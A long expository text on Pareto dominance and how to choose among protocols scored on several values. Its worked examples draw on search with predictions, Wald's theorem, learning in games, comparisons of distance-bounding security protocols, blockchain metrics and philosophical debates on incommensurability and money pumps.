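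The trade-off is harsher if the searcher can overlook the target. Suppose each look in the right box finds it with probability 1/2. A searcher who fully trusts the tip keeps looking in the predicted box forever. If she adopts that plan with any positive probability, her expected search time is infinite when the tip is wrong. She has to hedge within the search itself, by looking in the predicted box *k* times and then alternating, starting with the other box. For *k* = 1, 2 and 3, the pairs (consistency, robustness) are (3, 4), (2.5, 5) and (2.25, 6). Each extra look halves the gap between consistency and its minimum of 2, but adds 1 to robustness.

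Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that weighted sums find the whole frontier in any two-player zero-sum game with a prediction. Randomising between two strategies never gives a worse pair than the average of their pairs, so the frontier can't bend inwards.

### Wald's theorem: weights as probabilities

When the entries are circumstances, a decision-maker can treat the weights as probabilities, because dividing all of them by their total doesn't change the ranking. Statisticians call these probabilities a prior, and they call a protocol with the highest average score under some prior a Bayes rule. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, connects Bayes rules with dominance. In its simplest form it assumes that:

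- there are finitely many circumstances;
- the decision-maker may mix protocols at random, and scores a mixture by its average in each circumstance;
- the set of score vectors is compact.

Under these conditions, every Pareto-optimal protocol is a Bayes rule for some prior, and every other protocol is dominated by some Pareto-optimal Bayes rule. The first claim follows from the theorem for convex sets, since mixing makes the set convex, and the second also uses compactness. Conversely, a Bayes rule is Pareto-optimal if its prior gives every circumstance a positive probability.

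In the running example, A is a Bayes rule if password guessers are at least as likely as phone thieves, and B is one if phone thieves are at least as likely as password guessers. C is not a Bayes rule for any prior, because M, the equal mixture of A and B, dominates it.

With infinitely many circumstances, the theorem needs further conditions, and the class may have to include limits of Bayes rules. A standard example is estimating an unknown number, which could be any real number, by averaging several measurements with normally distributed errors. No other method has an average squared error at least as low for every true value and lower for some. This method is a limit of Bayes rules with increasingly spread-out priors, but it is not a Bayes rule for any prior.

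Wald's theorem does not identify the right prior. A designer who picks A acts as if guessers were at least as common as thieves, but she may have no opinion about that. She can still use the implied prior to check her choice. If a protocol ranks first only when she is nearly certain that nobody steals phones, she should ask whether she believes that.

### Scoring by the worst case

A designer who doesn't want to choose a prior often ranks protocols by their lowest score in any circumstance. This is the minimum rule applied to circumstances instead of values, so it is only weakly monotone. All three consensus protocols in the table take 11 rounds in their worst case, so the rule ties them, although OPT₀ strictly dominates the other two.

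In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) compares the worst-case rule with weighted sums for decisions made in steps, where the decision-maker has several models of how her actions affect what happens next. A policy's vector contains its total reward in each model, with later rewards discounted. His main example amounts to a choice between two buttons. In model 1, the first button gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, while the second does nothing. In model 2, the second button gives a reward of 4 and ends the process, while the first does nothing. Each step of delay halves the reward.

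| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First button, then second | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second button, then first | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| First button twice, then second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |

The worst-case rule ranks the first and third policies equally, although the first dominates the third. Pressing the first button a second time is pointless, because if model 1 were right the process would already have ended. The second press lowers the reward only in model 2, so it doesn't change the worst case, which model 1 already limits to 1. If the set of reward vectors is compact, at least one of the rule's winners is Pareto-optimal, and Grand-Clément finds one by taking the winner whose rewards have the highest sum. The rule never selects the second policy, which is also Pareto-optimal.

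Positive weights avoid this problem and can also reach the whole frontier in this example, provided policies can randomize and remember earlier steps. Memory matters because the decision-maker learns from the first press which model is right. If she follows the first policy with probability 1/3 and the second otherwise, she gets 0.67 in model 1 and 3.33 in model 2, which dominates tossing a coin at every step.

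If the models disagree about how actions change the state, finding the best policy can be NP-hard under either rule, even with only two models, so no known method solves every case quickly. The problem is manageable under both rules if the models differ only in their rewards.

### When others respond to the protocol

The assumption that circumstances don't depend on the protocol fails when other people see the protocol and respond to it. The example of the two farmers from the first section shows how this can reverse dominance. Suppose Anil announces a rule that he must follow, and Bala then chooses before Anil acts. Anil can announce that he will always use the pesticide, or that he will copy whatever Bala does.

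| Anil's rule | Bala uses integrated control | Bala uses the pesticide | Bala responds to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the pesticide | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Copy Bala | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If we hold Bala's choice fixed, always using the pesticide dominates copying. But Bala's choice depends on Anil's rule. If Anil always uses the pesticide, Bala gets 2 by using it too and only 1 otherwise. If Anil copies, Bala gets 3 from integrated control and 2 from the pesticide, so he chooses integrated control. Anil therefore does better by copying. This works only if Anil can't change his mind, because once Bala has chosen integrated control, Anil would gain by switching to the pesticide.

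The remedy is to treat Bala's aims, rather than his actions, as the circumstances, and to score each rule after he has responded to it. Suppose Bala might be self-interested or might use the pesticide whatever happens. Copying scores 3 in the first case and 2 in the second, while always using the pesticide scores 2 in both, so copying dominates. If he might also use integrated control whatever happens, copying scores 3 in that third case and always using the pesticide scores 4, so neither rule dominates.

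Dominance with fixed actions is safer against an opponent who only wants to do harm. If P does at least as well as Q against every attack, then P's worst result is no lower than Q's, even when the opponent chooses its attack in response to P. The worst result still depends on what the opponent sees. An intruder who knows that a website uses M, but not how the coin fell, can hold the average score to 5.5, while one who sees which login is running can hold it to 1.

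*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) scores protocols by their results after an opponent has responded to them. A learner and an opponent play the same game many times. The learner knows her own payoffs but not the opponent's, and she commits to an algorithm that chooses each action based on the history of play. The opponent sees the algorithm and plays the sequence of actions that is best for him. Each possible set of payoffs for the opponent is a circumstance, and the learner's score is her long-run average payoff after his best response. One algorithm dominates another if it does at least as well against every possible opponent and better against more than a negligible share of them.

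Researchers usually judge such algorithms by regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. A "no-regret" algorithm brings the average regret per round towards zero. A "no-swap-regret" algorithm also ensures that, in the long run, the learner couldn't have gained noticeably by replacing one action with another every time she played it, for example by going right whenever she had gone left.

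Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal. They also find large classes of games in which other algorithms dominate the popular "follow the regularized leader" algorithms. The regularized-leader algorithms favour the actions that would have done best so far, with a penalty that keeps them from changing too abruptly. They have no regret, but an opponent can exploit them by playing one way for half the game and then switching. Earlier work showed that when a bidder uses such an algorithm, an auctioneer can exploit its predictability to take the bidder's entire gain.

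The explanation uses an algorithm's "menu", the set of long-run results that the opponent can bring about. Each result specifies how often every pair of actions occurs, and the opponent picks the result he likes best. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, which consists of the results in which the learner best-responds to the opponent's mix of actions, and averages of those results. The menu of any other no-regret algorithm contains all of these results and may contain more. A no-regret menu with flat sides and finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal exactly when none of the results it adds to the no-swap-regret menu give the learner her lowest payoff on the menu.

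Suppose the learner's menu adds corners to the no-swap-regret menu, and she removes only an added corner where she gets her lowest payoff. An opponent who would have chosen that corner must choose something else, which can't be worse for her. An opponent who preferred another corner still chooses it. The smaller menu is therefore at least as good for her against every opponent, and better against some, who now move to a corner where she earns more. In the games studied, the menus of the regularized-leader family include such corners.

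These findings do not single out one best algorithm. There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal menus, and the algorithm that dominates a regularized-leader algorithm is often not a no-swap-regret algorithm. In some contract problems, both sides gain when the learner uses an algorithm that the opponent can exploit. A learner who has a guess about her opponent's aims can start with the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that would suit them both, while keeping the no-regret guarantee in case her guess is wrong.

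## How many protocols does the Pareto test eliminate in practice?

The share of protocols that the Pareto test eliminates varies widely. In one study of security protocols with eight attributes, the test and a weak security requirement together removed about 96% of the options. In a comparison of survey methods on two values, the test removes one option out of nine. The share depends on how many values there are, whether they rise and fall together, and how the designer treats scores that are nearly equal.

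### Distance-bounding protocols

A car with keyless entry unlocks when its key is nearby. Thieves can defeat the lock with a relay attack, in which one stands near the key, another stands near the car, and their radios pass messages between the key and the car. Encryption doesn't help, because the messages are genuine. A distance-bounding protocol measures how long the key takes to answer. The car sends a series of one-bit challenges, and the key must answer each one correctly and immediately. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes one microsecond, not counting the key's processing time, comes from at most 150 metres away. An attacker who guesses the answers gets through *n* rounds with probability (1/2)ⁿ.

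Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2015), in *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols*, compared 13 of these protocols, published between 1993 and 2014. They used eight attributes, and lower is better on all of them:

- the chance that "mafia fraud" succeeds, in which an attacker sits between the verifier (here, the car) and an honest device that is far away;
- the chance that "distance fraud" succeeds, in which the dishonest owner of a distant device makes it appear close;
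- the chance that "terrorist fraud" succeeds, in which a dishonest owner far away helps an accomplice, without enabling the accomplice to attack again alone;
- the number of bits exchanged in the timed rounds;
- the number of cryptographic operations the device performs;
- the memory the device needs;
- whether a further, untimed exchange has to follow the timed rounds;
- whether the timed messages contain more than one bit.

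A protocol's scores depend on its settings. Avoine and colleagues let the number of rounds run from 1 to 256. Nine of the protocols have no other setting, so each has 256 versions. The other four have a second setting and 26,880 versions between them, for a total of 29,184. A protocol survives the Pareto test if at least one of its versions does.

A protocol that does nothing would also survive. It exchanges no bits, performs no operations and uses no memory, so no real protocol can match it on those attributes, even though it stops no fraud at all. In general, any protocol that alone has the best score on one value is Pareto-optimal, however badly it does on the others. Avoine and colleagues therefore admit only versions whose chance of mafia fraud is at or below a fixed limit. Any limit below 1 excludes the protocol that does nothing. They repeated the test with six limits and counted these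 survivors:

| Limit on mafia fraud | Brands–Chaum | Swiss-Knife | Tree-based | SKI | Kim–Avoine | Poulidor | TMA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 256 | 255 | 400 | 254 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1,176 |
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 241 | 241 | 394 | 218 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1,100 |
| 2⁻³² | 225 | 225 | 368 | 179 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 2⁻⁶⁴ | 193 | 193 | 295 | 102 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 789 |
| 2⁻⁹⁶ | 161 | 161 | 223 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 577 |
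| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 129 | 129 | 150 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 415 |

Seven protocols have a surviving version under at least one limit. At a limit of 2⁻³², about one in four billion, the surviving version of each with the fewest bits exchanged looks like this:

| Protocol | Rounds | Distance fraud | Terrorist fraud | Operations | Final untimed exchange | Messages over one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brands–Chaum (1993) | 32 | 2⁻³² | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
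| Swiss-Knife (2008) | 32 | 2⁻¹³ | 2⁻¹³ | 2 | yes | no |
| Tree-based (2009) | 48 | 2⁻²¹ | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| Poulidor (2010) | 42 | 2⁻¹⁶ | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| Kim–Avoine (2011) | 37 | 2⁻² | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| SKI (2013) | 78 | 2⁻³² | 2⁻⁷⁸ | 1 | no | yes |
| TMA (2014) | 53 | 2⁻³² | 1 | 1 | no | no |

Of the 13 protocols, only Swiss-Knife and SKI offer any protection against terrorist fraud. SKI protects better in this table and needs fewer operations, but it needs more rounds and longer messages. Among the protocols that need only one operation and one-bit messages, TMA protects much better against distance fraud than Kim–Avoine but needs 16 more rounds.

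### Why six protocols dropped out

Brands and Chaum's protocol, the oldest of the 13, eliminates three later ones: MAD (2003), Bussard–Bagga (2005) and Rasmussen–Čapkun (2010). All four reduce the success probability of mafia and distance fraud to (1/2)ⁿ, none resists terrorist fraud, and all need the final untimed exchange. Brands and Chaum's protocol needs two cryptographic operations, while MAD and Bussard–Bagga need four each and Rasmussen–Čapkun needs three.

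Bussard and Bagga designed their protocol to resist terrorist fraud, which would have kept it on the Pareto frontier. Later work showed that its method of splitting the secret key was not enough, so Avoine and colleagues gave it a terrorist-fraud score of 1. A single attack can thus move a protocol off the frontier. The comparison also leaves out distance hijacking, a type of fraud that Cremers and colleagues described in 2012. If one of the three eliminated protocols resists distance hijacking better than Brands and Chaum's does, adding that resistance as a ninth value would bring the protocol back.

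The other three protocols eliminated were Hancke–Kuhn (2005), Munilla–Peinado (2006) and YKHL (2010). Hancke–Kuhn was the first distance-bounding protocol for very cheap devices, and several of the remaining protocols are based on it. It needs 39 rounds to reduce the success probability of both mafia and distance fraud to 2⁻¹⁶, while TMA needs 27, with the same number of operations and slightly less memory.

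Avoine and colleagues call the eliminated protocols obsolete and argue that designers of new protocols must show that theirs are undominated. That is a sensible minimum, but passing the test isn't much of an achievement, because a protocol can pass by being best at one thing. Whether some of the six pass also depends on how finely the scores are measured.

### Near-equal scores

Avoine and colleagues treat two fraud probabilities as equal if they differ by less than a factor of two and two memory sizes as equal if they differ by less than 1,024 bits. They liken this to the way car buyers ignore small differences in mileage and decide on price.

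The memory rule matters for the three protocols that Brands and Chaum's protocol eliminates. If every signature, commitment and random number takes 128 bits, Brands and Chaum's protocol needs 2n + 384 bits of memory for *n* rounds, Bussard and Bagga's needs 3n + 128, and Rasmussen and Čapkun's needs 512. A designer who counted every bit would have to keep Bussard and Bagga's, which needs less memory than Brands and Chaum's below 256 rounds, and Rasmussen and Čapkun's, which needs less above 64 rounds. These differences never reach 400 bits, so ignoring them is reasonable for most devices, but eliminating the two protocols then depends on a judgement about memory as well as on dominance.

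The rule for fraud counts two versions as equally secure unless the attacker's chances differ by at least a factor of two. Each extra round of Brands and Chaum's protocol exactly halves the attacker's chance, so all 256 versions survive at the loosest limit. Each extra round of TMA cuts the chance by a factor of only about 1.5. The version with one round fewer therefore counts as equally secure, and it dominates because it exchanges fewer bits. It is dominated in turn by the next shorter version, and so on down to the shortest version that meets the limit. So exactly one version of TMA survives at every limit, with 2 rounds at 1/2, 27 at 2⁻¹⁶ and 210 at 2⁻¹²⁸. A designer who ran the test at the loosest limit and only afterwards looked for strong security would find that the one remaining version of TMA lets through up to half of all attacks.

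Poulidor, which appears only at 2⁻¹⁶ and below, is another case. Avoine and colleagues suggest that this is because they had only an upper bound on its distance fraud, but no set of scores could produce this pattern with exact comparisons. If one version dominates another, its chance of mafia fraud is at least as low, so it meets every limit that the other meets, and tightening the limit can never add a survivor. With the tolerance, a dominating version may have almost twice the chance of mafia fraud, so a tighter limit can remove it while keeping the version it dominated. Designers who use tolerances should therefore apply minimum requirements before the dominance test.

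Tolerances can also make dominance run in a circle. Suppose that lower is better, that differences under 1 don't count, and that three protocols have these scores:

| Protocol | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Y | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

X beats Y by 1.2 on the first value, and the other two differences are only 0.6, so X dominates Y. Similarly, Y dominates Z because of the second value, and Z dominates X because of the third. Every protocol is dominated, so the test eliminates all three. The rule for fraud probabilities allows such cycles too, because there are three kinds of fraud and a factor of two is a difference of 1 on a base-2 logarithmic scale.

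Avoine and colleagues note that these circles arise because near-equality isn't transitive. Many small differences can add up to a large one. One remedy is to round the scores first, for example to whole kilobits, and then compare them exactly. Equality after rounding is transitive, so circles can't arise, but 1,023 and 1,024 bits then count as different. Another remedy is to count P as dominating Q only if P is at least as good on every value, with no tolerance, and better by a set margin on at least one. That relation is also transitive, but it eliminates fewer protocols.

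### Why more values leave more survivors

If two protocols have independent random scores on *d* values, the first beats the second on all of them with probability 1/2ᵈ. The chance that either dominates the other is twice that, which is 1/2 with two values and 1/128 with eight.

The expected number of survivors follows from a short argument. Let E(n, d) be that number for *n* protocols with independent random scores on *d* values and no ties. With one value there is a single winner, so E(n, 1) = 1. With more values, put the protocols in order on the last value, best first. The *k*th protocol in this order can only be dominated by one of the k − 1 before it, since it beats all the later ones on the last value. It therefore survives exactly when it is Pareto-optimal among the first *k* on the other d − 1 values. Those values have nothing to do with the order, so each of the first *k* has the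 same chance, E(k, d − 1)/k. Adding up these chances gives

E(n, d) = E(1, d − 1)/1 + E(2, d − 1)/2 + … + E(n, d − 1)/n.

For 1,000 protocols, the numbers are:

| Number of values | Expected survivors out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 8 | 537 |

Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel studied the average number of survivors among *n* random protocols in 1966, and Bentley and co-authors showed in 1978 that for a fixed number of values it grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of *n*. The number of survivors therefore rises slowly as protocols are added, but it rises quickly with the number of values. With eight values, the test typically discards fewer than half of a thousand random protocols.

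By this formula, about 5,000 of 29,184 random protocols with eight values would survive. In the distance-bounding study, 1,176 survived at the loosest limit. Ties are one reason for the smaller number, because a tie on a value never protects a protocol from dominance. Two of the eight attributes are yes-or-no, the number of operations runs only from 1 to 4, and 11 of the 13 protocols score the same on terrorist fraud. The tolerances create more ties.

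Correlation between the values also makes real counts differ from the formula. If two values rank the protocols in the same order, only the top one survives, and if they rank them in opposite orders, every protocol survives. Values that tend to rise together leave fewer survivors than the formula predicts, while values that tend to move in opposite directions leave more. Designers usually run the test because their values conflict, so when there are few ties, they should often expect more survivors than the formula predicts.

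### Asking voters about disagreement

In a recent example with only two values, almost no options are dominated. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, study how to measure disagreement in a population of voters. Asking voters to compare pairs of options isn't enough. Suppose that in one population all six rankings of *a*, *b* and *c* are equally common, while in another, half the voters rank them *a*, *b*, *c* and the other half *c*, *b*, *a*. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, although only the second consists of two opposed camps. A researcher can tell them apart by estimating how often each option comes first in a group of three.

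Ouaguenouni and colleagues compare two kinds of protocol for this. In a chain, a voter compares two options and then compares the winner with a third. In a ranking protocol, each voter ranks *k* options, which reveals the favourite in every group of three among them. A ranking of five options covers ten such groups. The two values are the number of comparisons each voter has to make and the total number for all voters, and lower is better for both. With ten options, the formulas in their appendix give the following numbers if all the estimates are to be within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence:

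| Protocol | Comparisons per voter | Voters | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | 2 | 229,800 | 459,600 |
| Rank three | 3 | 229,800 | 689,400 |
| Rank four | 5 | 57,450 | 287,250 |
| Rank five | 7 | 22,980 | 160,860 |
| Rank six | 10 | 11,490 | 114,900 |
| Rank all ten | 22 | 1,915 | 42,130 |

Ouaguenouni and colleagues list the ranking of three as Pareto-optimal, but by these formulas the chain dominates it, because both protocols need the same number of voters and the chain requires less of each voter. The theorem in their main text gives a smaller number of voters for the ranking, but one ranking of three options reveals the favourite in only one group of three, as the appendix assumes. The other eight of the nine possible protocols, including the rankings of seven, eight and nine options, are not dominated. Each longer ranking requires more of the voter and lowers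 the total, so ordering the rankings by one value reverses their order by the other.

### Blockchains on three axes

Blockchain designers often speak of a "trilemma" between decentralisation, security and scalability. BlockchainBench, a tool built at Ulm University in 2026, simulates different configurations of a blockchain and returns those that are Pareto-optimal on these three values.

Each of the three axes combines several metrics. BlockchainBench's *Metrics* lists 13 in total, including how evenly computers share the right to propose blocks, what an attack would cost and how many transactions the system confirms per second. According to BlockchainBench's *How the Pareto calculation works*, the tool rescales each metric from 0 to 1 over its observed range, averages the metrics for each axis, and tests the three averages for dominance. In its worked example, four runs score (1, 1, 0),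 (0, 0, 1), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0, 0), and the test eliminates only the last.

Reducing 13 metrics to three values makes the test eliminate more, but part of that elimination comes from weighting. Suppose one run scores 1 and 0 on two metrics of decentralisation, another scores 0.6 on both, and they tie on the other axes. The first run is better on one of the metrics, but the second dominates it because weighting the metrics equally gives the second 0.6 on that axis and the first 0.5. Adding another run can also reverse such a result, as it can whenever scores are rescaled to observed ranges.

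There is no standard choice of metrics. Aliyu, Kannengießer and Sunyaev (2025), in *From Concept to Measurement*, reviewed the literature on the trilemma and found the guidance on metrics fragmented and inconsistent, which makes it harder for designers to identify Pareto-optimal systems.

Whether two values appear to conflict can depend on how they are measured. Von Normann, Aliyu and colleagues, in *On the Trade-Off between Degree of Decentralization and Scalability*, measured 1,573 configurations of Tezos, a blockchain that chooses block proposers according to how many tokens they hold. The networks had between 6 and 126 validators, the computers that check transactions and propose blocks. Before adjustment, measures of decentralisation correlated negatively with speed and throughput, with rank correlations such as −0.12 and −0.34, mainly because larger networks are slower. After the researchers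 adjusted the measures for the number of validators, the correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.36.

The adjusted measures record how evenly a network of a given size divides work among its validators. By that standard, six equal validators are as decentralised as 126 equal validators. The smaller network is usually faster, so it may dominate the larger one. A designer who cares about the number of validators should either count it as a separate value or fix it in advance. Von Normann and colleagues recommend choosing a number of validators that gives enough decentralisation, then adjusting block timing and size for speed.

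### Scores estimated from samples

BlockchainBench ignores differences smaller than 10⁻⁹, which guards against rounding errors. But simulated scores also vary by chance. The example set-up in BlockchainBench's *Build and run* uses nine random rounds per configuration, and the average of nine rounds has a typical error of a third of the spread between single rounds, which is usually far more than 10⁻⁹.

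Chance errors can hide a real case of dominance or create a false one. Suppose C and D have true scores of (5, 5) and (4, 4), and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. C appears to dominate D in 58% of experiments, D appears to dominate C in 6%, and neither appears to dominate in the rest. If the designer runs each protocol nine times and averages the scores, C appears to dominate D 97% of the time.

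More values make the problem worse. If C were one point better than D on eight values instead of two, single measurements would show C ahead on all eight only 11% of the time. A frontier estimated across many values is therefore likely to contain protocols that are in fact dominated.

It can also show differences that don't exist. If a designer measures 100 identical protocols on two values, with independent errors, then by the formula above about five of them will appear to form a frontier that offers a choice between the two values. Their scores will also look too good, because protocols with lucky errors are more likely to reach the frontier. Measuring the survivors again on fresh data corrects the scores. Testing all the protocols on the same simulated situations also helps, because a difficult situation then tends to lower all their scores together and distorts the differences less.

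A designer can claim with 95% confidence that P beats Q on every value if P passes a separate test at the 5% level for each value. She doesn't need to correct for the number of values. If the claim is false, P fails to beat Q on at least one value, and the chance that P passes the test for that value by luck is at most 5%.

A claim about a whole frontier involves many pairs, and there she does need a correction. Ouaguenouni and colleagues use a method that works here too. If each score is the average of *T* independent results between 0 and 1, then all *m* estimated scores are within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

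T ≥ ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²).

P is then better than Q on every value if its estimates exceed Q's by more than 2ε on each. With an ε of 0.05 and 95% confidence, comparing four protocols on two values takes 1,154 runs per protocol. Comparing 29,184 protocols on eight values takes 3,210 runs per protocol, less than three times as many. Halving ε has a larger effect than this increase in protocols and values, because it quadruples the runs.

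The same bounds can confirm that P is undominated, if for every rival there is some value on which P is ahead by more than 2ε. Protocols that are neither clearly dominated nor clearly undominated need more runs, or should stay on the list. Exact ties are harder, because a designer can't prove from a finite sample that two scores are equal. If C and E (5, 4) really tie on the first value, she can establish at most that C is no more than slightly lower there and clearly higher on the second. She then has to decide how large a loss to ignore, and the tolerance she chooses can produce the chains and circles described above.

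## What can be done when neither protocol dominates?

The Pareto test usually leaves a decision-maker with several protocols and no ranking among them. In the running example, it discards D (4, 4) and leaves A (10, 1), B (1, 10) and C (5, 5). To choose among these three, she needs information that the scores don't contain, such as a rough idea of the weights or a minimum standard.

### What "unranked" means

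Two protocols can be unranked without being equally good. If A and C were equally good, any improvement to C would make it better than A, but raising C's first score to 5.1 would improve it and still leave the two unranked. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it also applies to choices without scores. Someone who can't decide between two careers usually still can't decide after one of them offers slightly higher pay, so she doesn't regard them as equally good.

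A pair can be unranked only because nobody has asked the decision-maker about it. A bank that cares far more about security than ease of use prefers A to C without hesitation, but the Pareto test doesn't use that preference. Another decision-maker may have compared A and C at length and still have no preference. The philosophical debate about incommensurable values concerns this second kind of case.

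Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says that incommensurable things "lack a common measure", but that philosophers have used the word for a "jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that some authors apply it to things that we can rank without being able to say how much better one is. Others, including Joseph Raz, apply it only to things we can't rank at all. For Raz, two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, and the sign of this is that slightly improving one of them doesn't make it better than the other.

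Ruth Chang thinks that two such options can still be comparable. She adds a fourth relation to "better", "worse" and "equally good", and calls the options "on a par". Her argument starts with a protocol scoring (5, 1), which is clearly worse than C. Raising its first score a little at a time turns it into A. She assumes that a tiny change in one respect never makes two comparable things incomparable, so C is comparable with every protocol in the chain, including A. *Parity and Comparability* objects that this premise, the "Small Unidimensional Difference Principle", leaves so little room for incomparability that Chang may be assuming what she wants to prove. Dominance violates the principle at the first step, because C dominates (5, 1) but not (5.01, 1). Anyone who thinks there is nothing more to say about A and C than their scores must therefore reject Chang's premise.

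John Broome explains the hard cases by vagueness. "Better", like "tall", has no exact boundary, so for some pairs it is neither true nor false that one is better. He argued that this vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, but *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) disputes this with a formal model that contains both. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) draws a similar distinction for preferences, using the example of someone comparing a career as a clarinettist with one in law. On one view her preferences are incomplete, and on the other they are indeterminate.

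On all of these positions, the decision-maker may choose either A or C. They differ on whether further thought could help her. If Raz is right about A and C, there is no ranking to find. If Broome is right, she can make her standard more precise, for instance by adopting exact weights, though she need not adopt one set rather than a slightly different one.

### Maximal and optimal choices

People often have to act before they have finished comparing their options. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "decisional inescapability" and gives it as one reason to distinguish maximal choices from optimal ones. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if none is better. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, illustrates the difference with three options: saving a life, winning some money, and winning slightly more money.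 Someone who can't rank saving the life against either prize has no optimal option, but saving the life and winning the larger prize are both maximal.

In the running example, A, B and C are maximal and none is optimal. A protocol that this literature calls Pareto-optimal is therefore maximal in Sen's terms. A decision-maker can choose any of the three if a maximal protocol is acceptable, but can't choose any protocol if it must be optimal.

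Sen's other reason is that preferences may depend on how the choice comes about, including who makes it. An engineer might be willing to let users pick the insecure login B for themselves, but not to impose it on them.

### Repeated choices

A series of choices can end badly even if each one looks permissible. Suppose a website uses login protocol C and an engineer proposes A. Neither is better overall, so the website may switch. A year later somebody proposes replacing A with D, and again neither is better. If the website switches again, it ends up with D, which is worse than C on both values.

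*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses sequences like this to argue that rational preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone with less than she could have kept for free, even though she had no reason to refuse any of them. The swaps from C to A to D are not a reliable pump, because she could just as reasonably turn down the last trade.

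She can also protect herself by refusing to give up C for A, since that swap could lead to D, which is worse than C, and can't lead to anything better than C. Gustafsson thinks that rationality requires her to refuse. Someone who has ended up with D should regret giving up C, because in the later swap she gave up only A, which she didn't prefer to D.

The precaution can itself be exploited. Suppose she has C, and a trader makes her up to four offers, all of which she knows in advance:

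| Offer | Result if she accepts | Result if she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4.5, 4.5), and the offers end | offer 2 |
| 2 | D (4, 4), and the offers end | offer 3 |
| 3 | A (10, 1), and the offers end | offer 4 |
| 4 | (9, 1) | she keeps C (5, 5) |

She works backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 4, C and (9, 1) are unranked, so she might accept or decline.
2. At offer 3, declining could therefore leave her with (9, 1), which is worse than A, and couldn't give her anything better than A. The precaution tells her to accept A.
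3. At offer 2, she is in effect choosing between D and A. They are unranked, so she might accept or decline.
4. At offer 1, declining could leave her with D, which is worse than (4.5, 4.5), and couldn't give her anything better. The precaution tells her to accept.

She ends up with (4.5, 4.5), although she could have kept C by refusing every offer. This time no permissible choices would have avoided that outcome, so Gustafsson concludes that her incomplete preferences are at fault.

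*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that such conclusions are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions, and that an assumption crucial to the money pump against incomplete preferences is probably false. Critics can reject "decision-tree separability", the claim that the rational choice now depends only on the options still open, not on those already turned down. Someone who rejects it can follow the simple rule of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down.

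The rule blocks both sequences. After swapping C for A, she refuses D because it is worse than C. In the trader's scheme, if she reaches offer 4, she has already turned down A, so she refuses (9, 1) and keeps C. She can safely decline the early offers because she knows she will end up with C or A.

Gustafsson would answer that C is no longer available when she chooses between A and D, so caring about it is like caring about a sunk cost. If she has no preference between A and D, a lost option shouldn't decide the matter. One reply is that the rule doesn't require her to act against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer D to A, and it guarantees that she never ends up with something worse than she could have had. A website team can easily follow the rule by keeping a list of the protocols it has rejected and testing each new proposal against that list as well as against the current protocol.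 The protection fails if new staff don't have the list.

A strictly monotone aggregator gives the same protection without a record, because a series of switches that never lowers the aggregator's total can't end at a protocol that an earlier one dominates. Gustafsson notes that completeness in this sense doesn't require a stored opinion about every pair, just as a calculator stores a method for adding numbers rather than a list of all possible sums.

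### Partial knowledge of the weights

A decision-maker who can't give exact weights may still be able to give a range. If the weight on the first value is *w* and the weight on the second is 1 − *w*, the totals at three values of *w* are:

| Weight *w* | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 5 | 4 |

A beats B, C and D for every *w* between 0.6 and 0.8, so if the weight lies in that range, she can choose A without knowing it exactly. She needs to check only the two ends, because each total changes at a constant rate as *w* changes. In effect, she runs the Pareto test again with the totals at 0.6 and 0.8 in place of the original two values. If the protocols serve more than two values, the possible weights usually form a region with several corners, and she compares the totals at each corner.

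Even very vague information can be enough. If she knows only that a point on the first value is worth at least as much as a point on the second, she can infer that *w* is at least 0.5. A then beats C and D, and beats or ties with B.

If we know only that *w* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, we can't rank any two of the three protocols. C beats A only when *w* is below 4/9 and beats B only when *w* is above 5/9, so no weight makes it the best of the three. Comparing protocols in pairs therefore doesn't eliminate C, but a designer who keeps only protocols that could come first would drop it. Dropping C is safe only if the decision-maker uses a weighted sum.

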